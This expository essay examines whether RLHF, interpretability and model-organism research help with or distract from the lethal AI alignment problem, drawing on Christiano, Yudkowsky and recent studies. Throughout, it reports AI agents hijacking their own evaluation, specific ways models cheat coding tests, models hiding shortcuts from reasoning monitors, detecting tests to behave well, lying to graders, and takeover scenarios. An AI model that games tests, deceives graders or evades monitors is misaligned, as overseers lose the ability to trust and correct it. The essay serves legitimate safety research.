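RLHF made AI more useful, so it may have sped up the development of dangerous systems. This would be a different harm from drawing researchers away from the alignment problem, but it matters to the same critics, because Yudkowsky's complaint rests partly on how little time is left.

Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He argued that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their profits, and that imitation worked nearly as well. In imitation, also called supervised training, people write good answers and the model learns to produce similar ones.

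Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, strongly disagreed. He guessed that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he saw as the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3.

The $10 billion and the few days measure different things. Habryka was estimating the effect of a product that OpenAI released almost two years after Christiano left. He put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, counting spending inside large companies, so his $10 billion was 2% to 5% of the total. Christiano said he could probably accept this figure if investment was defined that broadly, but they still disagreed about how much time it represented.

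| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| How much of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF | Little, since imitation would have done about as well | At least half |

Habryka's estimate was higher because he thought the new money went more directly into building AGI and that a race between large companies would make regulation harder. His figures imply that RLHF brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks.

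The two men disagreed most about how much RLHF had contributed. Christiano thought that ChatGPT caused a stir because OpenAI had trained it to hold a conversation, because many more people could easily try it, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed by the time GPT-4 came out at the latest. In early 2023, Habryka treated Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for its aggressive replies, as a test of how much RLHF mattered. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it by imitation, without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that a chatbot trained this way was not a viable product. Another participant blamed poor training data, since earlier models trained without RLHF did not share the chatbot's obvious tendency to repeat itself.

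Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, later took a view closer to Habryka's. In an October 2026 BetaKit article, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he credits RLHF with making public chatbots possible and giving OpenAI a huge advantage over Google. That makes it hard to argue that RLHF was commercially unimportant, but it doesn't show how long other companies would have taken to develop it.

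Even Habryka's highest figure is only months. If six people were working on the theoretical programmes that Soares favoured, losing 16 weeks would mean losing a little under two researcher-years. The loss to governments, which might have used the time to regulate, is harder to estimate and could be more serious.

### What raters cannot see

Another objection is that RLHF hides problems. It trains a model to avoid behavior that looks bad, so behavior that is bad but looks fine can remain. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, or let weak raters train a model and have stronger raters check the results. He also doubted that leaving faults visible would have forced anyone to find a deeper solution, because companies would have covered them up with cruder methods.

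Yudkowsky makes a more basic objection in item 18 of *AGI Ruin* (the version MIRI maintains). He argues that a reward signal is never a reliable record of whether an AI did what people wanted, because the AI can also get a high reward by deceiving or corrupting the people who give it, or by replacing them with another source of the signal. If the AI pursues the signal strongly enough, it has a reason to take control of the source.

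Item 20 concerns what the AI learns from human raters even when they are neither deliberately deceived nor replaced. These raters make systematic errors, and a model that accurately predicts their ratings must also predict their errors. It therefore learns to give some outputs its highest scores because people misjudge them.

Suppose raters choose a confident answer with a subtle mistake over a hesitant but correct one 70% of the time. Under the formula, the reward model fits these choices best if it scores the wrong answer about 0.85 higher than the right one. Hiring ten times as many raters strengthens the evidence for the wrong ranking. If the errors were random slips, and raters still chose the correct answer 70% of the time, more raters would strengthen the evidence for the right ranking.

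Casper and colleagues found evidence of such errors in existing research. In one experiment, people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries still missed more than half of the critical errors. Other studies found that people overlooked security holes in code written with AI help, and that models trained with RLHF could sound confident when they were wrong. Casper and colleagues divided the problems of RLHF into those that better practice could fix, such as careless raters, and fundamental ones that would require a different method or extra safeguards. The fundamental problems included people's inability to judge very difficult work and a model's ability to mislead them.

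Sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, is the everyday version of this problem. In 2023 its cause was uncertain, because models that had never been through RLHF also flattered people. RLHF did not eliminate sycophancy and sometimes made it worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such ratings can favour agreeable replies.

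Both sides can find support in that episode. People noticed the flattery within days and OpenAI reversed the change, much as the 2017 researchers noticed the robot hand and drew lines on the scene. Christiano's defence relies on this kind of correction. But in both cases somebody could see that the output was bad, whereas Item 20 is about outputs whose faults the raters can't see. That problem becomes more important as AI systems take on work that people can't check.

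Reliability is a related problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Perhaps It Is A Bad Thing That The World's Leading AI Companies*, written just after ChatGPT's release, describes an attempt by Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, to train a story-writing model to avoid violence. The laboratory had to find and penalise about 6,000 bad responses to halve their rate. If each further 6,000 halved the rate again, cutting it to a thousandth of the original would take about 60,000. A company can sell a chatbot that occasionally misbehaves, but Yudkowsky is worried about a system that could cause a catastrophe by misbehaving once.

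### Do language models already know what people value?

The success of chatbots also led to an argument about MIRI's earlier claims. One of the three questions in MIRI's 2014 agenda was how to specify goals that are good for people. In 2023, Matthew Barnett, later a co-author of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argued that language models had come close to answering it. If someone describes a situation to such a model and asks how good or bad it is, the reply will usually match an ordinary person's judgement.

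Barnett cited a MIRI-linked page from 2017, which he assumed Yudkowsky had written. It described a function that takes a complete physical description of the world and returns how valuable that world is. The page suggested that such a function probably solves the whole problem of identifying human values, and added that no formal proposal for obtaining one had survived immediate criticism. Barnett thought that either Yudkowsky had wanted a function with much better moral judgement than people have, which Barnett considered unnecessary for survival, or language models were now close to solving a problem that Yudkowsky had regarded as unsolved.

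Barnett did not conclude that alignment is easy. He agreed that nobody knew how to make an AI adopt the intended goal, and he thought a complete solution would probably require a much better understanding of what happens inside neural networks.

John Wentworth answered with his account of how people at MIRI see the problem. He wrote that what people say about their values is not the same as their values. For the reasons in items 18 and 20, he expected a lethal result if a powerful AI tried as hard as possible to produce descriptions that people approve of. The hard part is to give the AI a concept that matches the human one, in a form its planning can use as a target, and then to direct its planning at that concept. He thought this difficulty remains even for modest targets such as "don't kill all the humans". A fraudster can know what an honest accountant would do and still be dishonest.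 Likewise, an AI's correct answers to moral questions don't show that anyone has overcome the difficulty.

Wentworth gave two reasons why good answers would not be enough even for an AI only slightly more capable than people. The first was that present models already exploit the gap between what people ask for and what they want. The second was that the slightly more capable AI would help build its successors, so its values would have to be good enough to keep the whole series safe. Another participant pointed out that humanity fails this test too, since it is now building successors that might kill it.

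Before Barnett wrote, Soares had said that MIRI never expected moral questions to be especially hard for a language model. But Wentworth admitted that neither he nor anyone at MIRI had explained the underlying view very clearly. He was confident that Yudkowsky and Soares would have agreed with his summary in 2016, but he couldn't prove it. Barnett therefore has a reasonable case that MIRI's writings made one part of the problem look harder than it turned out to be. His argument doesn't address the part that MIRI now calls lethal, as he acknowledged.

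Later experiments suggest that training can sometimes use what a model has already learned about goodness. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that some people, including Yudkowsky, saw hope in a 2025 study in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made a model bad in general. Training on a few good examples might then make a model good in general. That would direct a system at a concept it already has, although nobody knows whether the effect would last in a much more capable system.

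### Diluting a consensus

One of the objections that Christiano answered in January 2023 was the dilution charge itself. It holds that training AI on human judgements cannot work for dangerous systems, that everyone in the field ought to agree on this, and that research on RLHF obscures the fact and "dilutes" the consensus. Christiano accepted that if the approach really was hopeless, this would be a powerful argument, because most of the benefits he claimed would not exist. He denied that anyone had shown it to be hopeless, and named three gaps in the case:

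- The arguments for failure mostly apply to systems beyond human level, and it was unclear how far beyond.
- Nobody knew how likely a model was to become deceptive if developers took simple countermeasures. He thought the existing arguments made it plausible, but could not justify a probability of 90% instead of 50%.
- Nobody had ruled out fundamental improvements to RLHF.

Events in mid-2026 bear on all three. OpenAI tested a group of AI agents on cybersecurity problems. Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026) reports that the agents, instead of solving the problems as intended, looked for information about their own evaluation, interfered with logs, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. They ended up in control of the computers running their test.

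This was reward hacking on a much larger scale than an endless game of *Pong*, but it was not a direct failure of RLHF. Developers now also train models on huge numbers of tasks that a program grades. Some of those tasks are faulty or impossible, so models can score only by cheating. Item 18 applies because the agents targeted the process that produced their score, but item 20 does not, since no human rater is involved.

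In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of a Claude model that it had trained on the worst graded tasks it could find. The model cheated often, but it still refused to help an ordinary user plan a terrorist attack. It dropped such refusals when the researchers told it they were grading the task and made the grader clearly visible. Astral Codex Ten contrasts this with the 2025 study, because the bad behaviour was limited to graded tasks. Anthropic's earlier research had found cheating that spread to lying and dangerous advice, according to Fox News' *When AI cheats*. The August result also supports Wentworth's answer to Barnett, because the model could evidently tell that the request was harmful, but a visible grader was enough to change what it did.

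Christiano discussed the Hugging Face case in three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He would put the chance of a takeover at about even if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way. According to Wiblin's programme's summary of his reasoning, current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes.

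Christiano stresses that his probabilities are personal judgements, and they have changed quickly. In September, he estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Two months later, he said in a podcast that the risk for the coming year looked more like 10% than 1%.

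In early 2023, in the discussion below his defence of RLHF, Christiano had already described the same danger as the lectures, so they need not be read as an admission that RLHF's critics were right. He wrote that an AI trained to get high reward might behave well until it could overpower its overseers, and then seize the reward. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that apart from the timing, Christiano might have outlined much the same world in 2016. Christiano says his biggest mistake was expecting AI progress to be far slower than it has been.

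The speed matters because his defence relied on systems improving gradually, so that people would have time to solve the basic problem, observe the next one and solve that too. He has now seen a next problem, and he told reporters in October 2026 that RLHF is "extremely difficult to scale" and will probably break down at some point. In the lectures he called the available fixes promising but partial. The critics' case is now stronger on timing, since serious attempts to capture a grader have appeared before AI surpasses people at everything. Their case on improvements still has a gap, because a method that has not yet worked may work later.

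The same events undermine the critics' first premise, that the lethal problem barely appears in weak systems. According to the account published with the lectures, the Hugging Face break-in went almost as an attempted takeover would, except mainly that the agents did not see humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely. Yudkowsky could answer that the missing parts are the ones that matter and that they will appear only when it is too late. Even so, researchers now have a survivable example of AI agents taking control of the process that judges them, which MIRI could study only in equations in 2015.

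The evidence on the second premise is more mixed. RLHF and the research that followed it do address the lethal problem to some extent, because people can now produce parts of it, measure them and test remedies. They are still some way from a remedy that works on a system able to defeat its overseers. Christiano is not confident that theory will supply one either. His Alignment Research Center's work is meant as a backup in case present methods fail, and BetaKit reports that he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

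## Interpretability as a reply

In training on human feedback, raters judge a model by its outputs, so faults they can't see may survive. Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network is computing by examining its internal workings. It is easier to defend against the dilution charge because the critics largely exempted it. In 2021 Yudkowsky called Chris Olah exceptional for working on a path to something important, though he predicted that Olah would get "far too little done far too late". Soares endorsed the research and wanted more of it. Bensinger thought the field's main bottleneck was understanding what goes on inside AI systems.

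The exemption covers about a fifth of technical AI safety researchers, by McAleese's count. The critics accept that these researchers could help with the lethal problem, but doubt that they will get far enough in time.

### Why the critics still expected too little

Three items in *AGI Ruin*, as MIRI now publishes it, explain Yudkowsky's doubts.

- **Item 25:** Nobody knows what is going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices" of numbers that make up a network. Graphs of where a network directs its attention don't reveal whether it was planning to kill anyone.
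- **Item 26:** Knowing would not be enough. If one company found such a plan in a medium-strength system and refused to run it, a rival could still destroy the world two years later. The discovery would not teach anyone how to build a stronger system without such a plan.
- **Item 27:** Training a system against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly makes its thoughts more aligned and partly makes the unaligned ones harder to detect.

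Soares thought that interpretability would solve the hard problem only if it succeeded so wildly that it met three conditions:

1. The tools still work on fairly difficult concepts in an AGI that has gone through the sharp left turn.
2. That AGI happens to have a design that makes it especially easy to aim at a concept its developers choose.
3. The tools give developers such a deep understanding of this alien mind that they can use it to do the aiming.

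Soares was sceptical of all three. To explain why tools might stop working, he imagined someone scanning mammals' brains throughout their evolution. Up to the primates, this person can use the scans to decode vision well. Then the animals invent language and abstract mathematics, and the person can no longer make sense of much that matters. Soares also thought researchers were aiming at easier targets than his conditions. He still considered those targets worth reaching, because better tools would make some other plan more effective, if anyone found one.

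Christiano thought Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about how much researchers could come to understand and what they could do with that understanding. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he called Yudkowsky "mostly ignorant about the current state of the field" and said Yudkowsky's position rested on general intuitions. Christiano agreed that the problem looked hard and that many people were unreasonably optimistic, but he objected to Yudkowsky's confidence. He also said Yudkowsky dismisses a line of research by attacking one version of it, and gave the use of interpretability tools in training as an example.

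### How to read a network

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces more text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to brain activity, which is also hard to decode.

The easiest way to read activations is with a linear probe. A researcher might, for example, collect prompts that ask for help with a crime and prompts that don't, and record the model's activations for each. The probe multiplies every number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the total is high for criminal requests and low for the others. A probe works only if the researcher already knows what to look for and has labelled examples of it.

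A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns a long list of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation by adding together a few of them. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the usual way of keeping the number small, which is to penalise the total strength of the features used. In its simplest form, training minimises

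(squared error of the rebuilt activation) + λ × (sum of the feature strengths),

where λ sets how much brevity matters. Suppose an activation is just the pair of numbers (3, 4), and the autoencoder has learned the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the pair exactly as 3A + 4B or as 5C. The strengths sum to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favours C. A researcher then reads the texts in which C is strongest and gives it a name, such as "rabbits".

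But if the model in this example was combining two separate concepts, A and B, the autoencoder has found a concept that the model doesn't use, and the error won't show up in its training score.

Attribution graphs trace how a model reaches an answer by estimating how much each feature affected a particular output and linking the features that mattered most. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one use at Anthropic. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculating tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The graph showed features for "ends in 91" that were active while the model was still reading the question. The model's final answer depended partly on the tool's result, but more on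 this earlier calculation.

The new method in that study translates activations into English using two copies of the model being studied. One copy describes an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, on the theory that a description good enough to rebuild an activation must contain much of its information. A score of 0 means the pair does no better than guessing the average activation, and 1 means a perfect match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions still miss 20% to 40% of the variation.

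The descriptions also contain made-up details. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records may cite a chronicle that the text never mentions. The broad theme is usually right, and true statements are more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words, so the researchers trust repeated themes more than single details.

### What the tools have found

Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that a Claude model plans its rhymes. Given a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model was considering "rabbit" before it began the next line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same in Opus 4.6 and then tested whether the plan had any effect. In a text description of the model's activations, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese". They then turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's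 own. The edit worked about half the time, and the model's line typically ended in "mouse" or "house". This is good evidence that the description had picked up something the model was using, although such edits give only loose control over what it writes.

In another case, researchers used the descriptions to find out why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

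Interpretability has also made a safety test more informative. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction representing "this is a test", and subtracted it. The rate rose to roughly 8%. The DeepMind team warns that it is hard to be sure such a change in behaviour isn't a side effect of altering the model. Even so, without this work Anthropic would have had only the 0% result, which was very weak evidence that the model was aligned.

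Models don't always mention such suspicions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, described the activations at 50 random points in each transcript, and flagged the transcript if any description showed awareness of a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. They flagged only two of 50 transcripts of real programming work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

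Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked their measure indirectly. It tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic, as a valid measure should. But in a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the model's own writing showed suspicion more often than the descriptions did, apparently because 50 points are a small sample of a long reply.

The hardest trial so far was an exercise that Anthropic ran in 2025. Its researchers gave a model a hidden objective, and other researchers who didn't know what it was tried to find it. The first group trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in the reward models used for RLHF, such as favoring chocolate in recipes and penalizing advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. A behavior such as adding chocolate to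 an omelette was therefore only a clue, and the investigators had to discover that the model was pursuing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

DeepMind's team counts the extraction of a hidden goal as a real success of sparse autoencoders. In a follow-up study, AI agents doing the same investigation succeeded with an autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on data that didn't. This makes the original success less impressive, because the autoencoder may have worked largely as an elaborate way to search for incriminating text, which a developer worried about an unknown goal can't count on having.

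In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with tools trained only on generic text. Agents that could read descriptions of the activations sometimes found the hidden objective without access to the model's training data. Typically, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions, and found a phrase such as "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders trained on the same generic text revealed the model's tendency to add chocolate but not the reason for it.

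This is the closest anyone has come to answering Yudkowsky's question about what a model is planning, but the result depended on where in the network the researchers looked. Descriptions taken just before the middle named the reward models, while descriptions taken two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not what connected them. In this case the researchers knew the right answer, so they could tell which place was better.

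### Setbacks and a smaller aim

Sparse autoencoders were the field's main hope for several years, but they have done badly in fair comparisons. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful requests. The team had 4,046 examples for training and 3,850 from different sources for a harder test, which included unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. They expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to handle unfamiliar cases better than an ordinary linear probe.

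| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit even the training examples | Much worse than the probe |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Good | Distinctly worse than the probe |

Training the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders did help the team notice flaws in its data, such as one kind of prompt that tended to end in brackets. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 conference paper, found that simple methods could find such flaws about as well, and that adding autoencoders to a set of ordinary probes gave no consistent improvement.

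*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports on autoencoders trained on language models with random weights, which have no learned concepts to find. In many settings, these autoencoders scored about as well as those trained on real models, both at rebuilding activations and at producing features that another AI could explain. Researchers who relied on those scores could therefore have kept improving them without learning more about how a model works.

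DeepMind's team stopped giving priority to basic research on autoencoders. In December 2025 it also gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks, because progress had been disappointing and the goal still seemed "far out of reach". It now picks a practical problem that matters for AGI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested, and tries the simplest methods first. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already lowered his hopes. In a summary of a July 2025 interview with him, Wiblin writes that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people muddle through, if they combine it with other methods.

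If the misses were random, a method that met that standard would detect a given concept about 81% of the time, and a dangerous plan with many steps would be hard to overlook. But the misses would not be random if the system had a reason to hide something.

The change of aim has revived the dilution charge within interpretability. A 2026 critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that the new approach judges every method by whether it beats simpler ones at some task, so a method that passes survives whether or not it helps anyone understand a model. This is close to Wentworth's complaint about streetlighting. DeepMind's team has a strong answer. It spent much of 2024 pursuing understanding without such a test and learned little about whether autoencoders worked. Yudkowsky had said that the field could not recognise real progress. Here, researchers tested their own favoured method,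 reported that it failed and changed course, which is hard to reconcile with a field that cares only about appearing to succeed.

### Training against a detector

Item 27 is the most specific of Yudkowsky's warnings, and both its halves can be true. Suppose a company has 100 candidate models, 40 of which have a harmful plan, and its detector catches 36 of those. The company discards the 36 and keeps the other 64, four of which are harmful. The share of harmful models has fallen from 40% to about 6%, which is a real improvement, but the detector flags none of the four that remain. Training against the detector is riskier than discarding models once, because training changes a model thousands of times and can push it towards new ways of evading detection.

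Google ran something like this experiment by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Google reported that shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have greatly overestimated the improvement. Google gave the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

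This supports item 27, but only for written reasoning. Training can change what a model writes while leaving its decisions much the same, whereas activations are part of the computation that leads to the decision. A model can easily leave the word "cheat" out of its reasoning, but to cheat deliberately it must represent the plan somewhere.

Reading activations can therefore reveal what the written reasoning omits. In one case, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. Its written output didn't discuss this, but descriptions of its activations referred to misleading whoever graded the task.

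Written reasoning is still useful. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi reports that the reasoning of Google's model is readable by default. He says the model can often defeat monitoring when it has a motive, but does worse on hard tasks when it tries to. He quotes a passage in which the model, whose behaviour alone would have looked honest, decides against hijacking a compiler because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper.

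Item 27 also applies to internal detectors. Training against a detector could teach a model to carry the same plan in a pattern the detector doesn't recognise. Even the best descriptions miss at least a fifth of the variation in the activations, which leaves plenty of room for such patterns. The descriptions can also become garbled even as their scores improve, as some did in early experiments without the initial training on summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a hidden code in the finished version, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced accuracy only slightly, but they expect that enough further training would produce one.

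Christiano's objection applies here, because developers don't have to train against their detectors. They can keep some out of training and use them only for inspection. Those detectors can still warn of a problem, but developers then have to decide how to respond. A company that retrains its model in various ways until the detector stops flagging it is also selecting for models that the detector can't catch, though more slowly than by training against it. To avoid this, the company has to find out why the model went wrong and fix the cause, as Anthropic's researchers could once they had traced the Russian answers to bad data.

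### How far the field has come

Of Soares's three conditions, the one about tools that keep working has the most supporting evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method on three Claude models of different sizes and generations. It reconstructed activations less accurately for Opus 4.6, the most capable model, than for the other two, but its descriptions for Opus 4.6 were the most informative on four of five tests. Since the system that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of the model it describes, it should become more capable as models do.

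Soares considered a similar idea in 2022, in which developers train a second system to report what the first one knows. He replied that if the second system keeps up with the first through the sharp left turn, developers have to keep it truthful too, which is the original problem again. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that their describer is honest even when the model is not, because training rewards it for complete descriptions. If AI improves gradually, researchers can keep checking the describer's honesty on each new model. But if Soares is right about a sudden change, success on earlier models is weak evidence that the describer will stay honest.

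There is less evidence that developers could aim an AGI at a concept of their choice. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 could see that it would get a reward for even numbers, and it nearly always gave an even number when a user asked for an odd one. When the researchers altered its activations so that "reward" became "penalty", it gave an odd number much more often. The edit changed the model's behavior by changing how it represented its situation. But it affected one reply, and Soares was asking for a goal that lasts while the system becomes far more capable.

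Interpretability researchers are furthest from understanding a mind well enough to aim it. DeepMind's team has stopped pursuing so complete an understanding, though it says others may reasonably continue. Soares said in 2022 that he would count interpretability as a real attempt on the central problem if ambitious researchers focused on the sharp left turn. By that standard, less of the field qualifies for the exemption now than did then. Many interpretability researchers have chosen problems they can test on current models, as other near-term safety researchers do. Some of those problems, such as a model behaving well because it has noticed a test, are on Yudkowsky's own list of lethal difficulties.

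## Model organisms as a reply

Biologists study fruit flies and mice to learn about processes that are hard to study in people. In AI safety, a model organism is a model that researchers deliberately misalign in some way so that they can study the failure. One example is the model with a hidden objective that some of Anthropic's researchers had others investigate.

Research on model organisms is the strongest reply to the dilution charge because it uses present systems to study the failures that the critics fear. Bensinger could say that a cautious image classifier has little to do with a dangerous AGI, but that is harder to say of a model that tries to sabotage safety research. The reply also doesn't depend on finding a remedy that works, because researchers learn something useful when a remedy fails on a model organism, provided that the model's small-scale misbehavior resembles the lethal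 kind.

### From a wish to a research programme

In his January 2023 defence of RLHF, Christiano listed several kinds of follow-up work that excited him. One was to create "in vitro examples" of problems like those that might eventually kill everyone, such as an agent that behaves well in training and later turns on its overseers to get more reward.

In August 2023, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic turned this idea into a research programme in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, and thanked Christiano among others. They wrote that the field had almost no strong evidence about AI systems that trick their trainers, so researchers were choosing projects based on philosophical arguments. They divided an AI takeover into parts, such as having a misaligned goal, deceiving people about it, and recognising whether one is in training or in use. They proposed producing each part separately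 and then trying to combine them.

Hubinger and colleagues also wanted to measure how far off a failure was by how much help a model needed to show it. If researchers have to train or prompt a model to misbehave, they have shown only that it can misbehave. The evidence is stronger if the failure appears in training that merely makes it likely, stronger still if it appears in normal training, and strongest if it appears in training designed to prevent it.

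Proponents of model organisms expected either result to be useful. If failures were easy to produce, researchers would have test cases, and the examples might persuade governments and companies to act, as evidence of damage to the ozone layer had done. If failures were hard to produce, that would suggest alignment was easier than expected. Yudkowsky could not accept this second inference, because he thinks many lethal problems do not appear naturally in weak systems. Failing to produce one there would give him little evidence about strong systems.

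Others have worried about building misaligned AI on purpose, and one reader compared it to preparing for nuclear proliferation by testing atomic bombs. Hubinger and colleagues answered that they would only modify existing models, which were too weak to do serious harm, and that this was a reason to start early.

Several groups have since shown that models can hide their aims from overseers, and that safety training does not always remove this behavior. Two other lines of work are more directly relevant to the dilution charge, because the models in both did far worse things than they were trained to do.

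### Insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for programming help and the assistant supplies code with security holes. The user hasn't asked for the holes, and the assistant doesn't mention them. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. When the researchers made the questions look more like coding tasks, the rate rose to 65%. Models trained this way praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

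Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it wrote the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset appeared to cause broad misalignment, so insecure code alone was not enough. They suggested that the assistant's apparent intentions mattered, since providing insecure code for a class does not imply that the assistant is malicious.

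*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. Other researchers have since produced it with different data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models trained on narrow medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time on prompts outside those subjects.

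### Cheating on coding tests

No company would deliberately train its assistant to write insecure code. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to normal practice in November 2025, when they used coding tasks from the company's own reinforcement learning. A model earned its reward by writing a program that passed automatic tests, and it could cheat in at least three ways:

- end the program with a success signal before the tests ran
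- create an object that counts as equal to anything it is compared with
- alter the test report so that every result reads "passed".

Golechha, Black and Bloom describe two versions of the experiment in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In one, the researchers described the tricks in the model's instructions. In the other, they first trained the model on invented blog posts, research papers and other documents that discussed the tricks.

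Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in tests unrelated to the coding tasks. They pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious people, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to sabotage safety research. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, describe the effect as strong and consistent across all of Anthropic's evaluations. The training had rewarded only passing the coding tests.

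Anthropic's researchers then tried several remedies.

- **Preventing the cheating** also prevented the wider misalignment.
- **Safety training with human feedback** on ordinary conversations removed the misalignment from tests that resembled conversations. In tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent, up to 70% of it remained. More varied safety training worked better.
- **Inoculation prompting** means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheated, but its wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

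MacDiarmid and colleagues think that inoculation works because models learn from human writing to associate cheating with bad character, and permission to cheat breaks that association. The teaching examples in Betley's study may have worked similarly. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has started using inoculation to train Claude.

### Local patches

Yudkowsky had answered this kind of research in advance. In item 14 of MIRI's version of *AGI Ruin*, he expects that training a weak system not to attempt a takeover would yield only "not-particularly-coherent local patches". He adds that a dangerous system would also be outside the researchers' experience, since they would have worked only with systems that could not kill them.

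He had used arithmetic to explain the point in the 2021 chat. If developers train a young AI to expect 2 + 2 to equal 5 in certain special contexts, a far more capable version will probably work out that the answer is 4, because the general rules of arithmetic carry over to new situations better than the exception does. He expected a trained aversion to manipulating people to fail in the same way.

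Experiments in 2026 support part of this, because some remedies were local even in present models. Dubiński and colleagues applied common remedies for emergent misalignment, then asked the models a set of ordinary questions and a set containing a cue that recalled the training data.

| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% when asked to answer in a code template |
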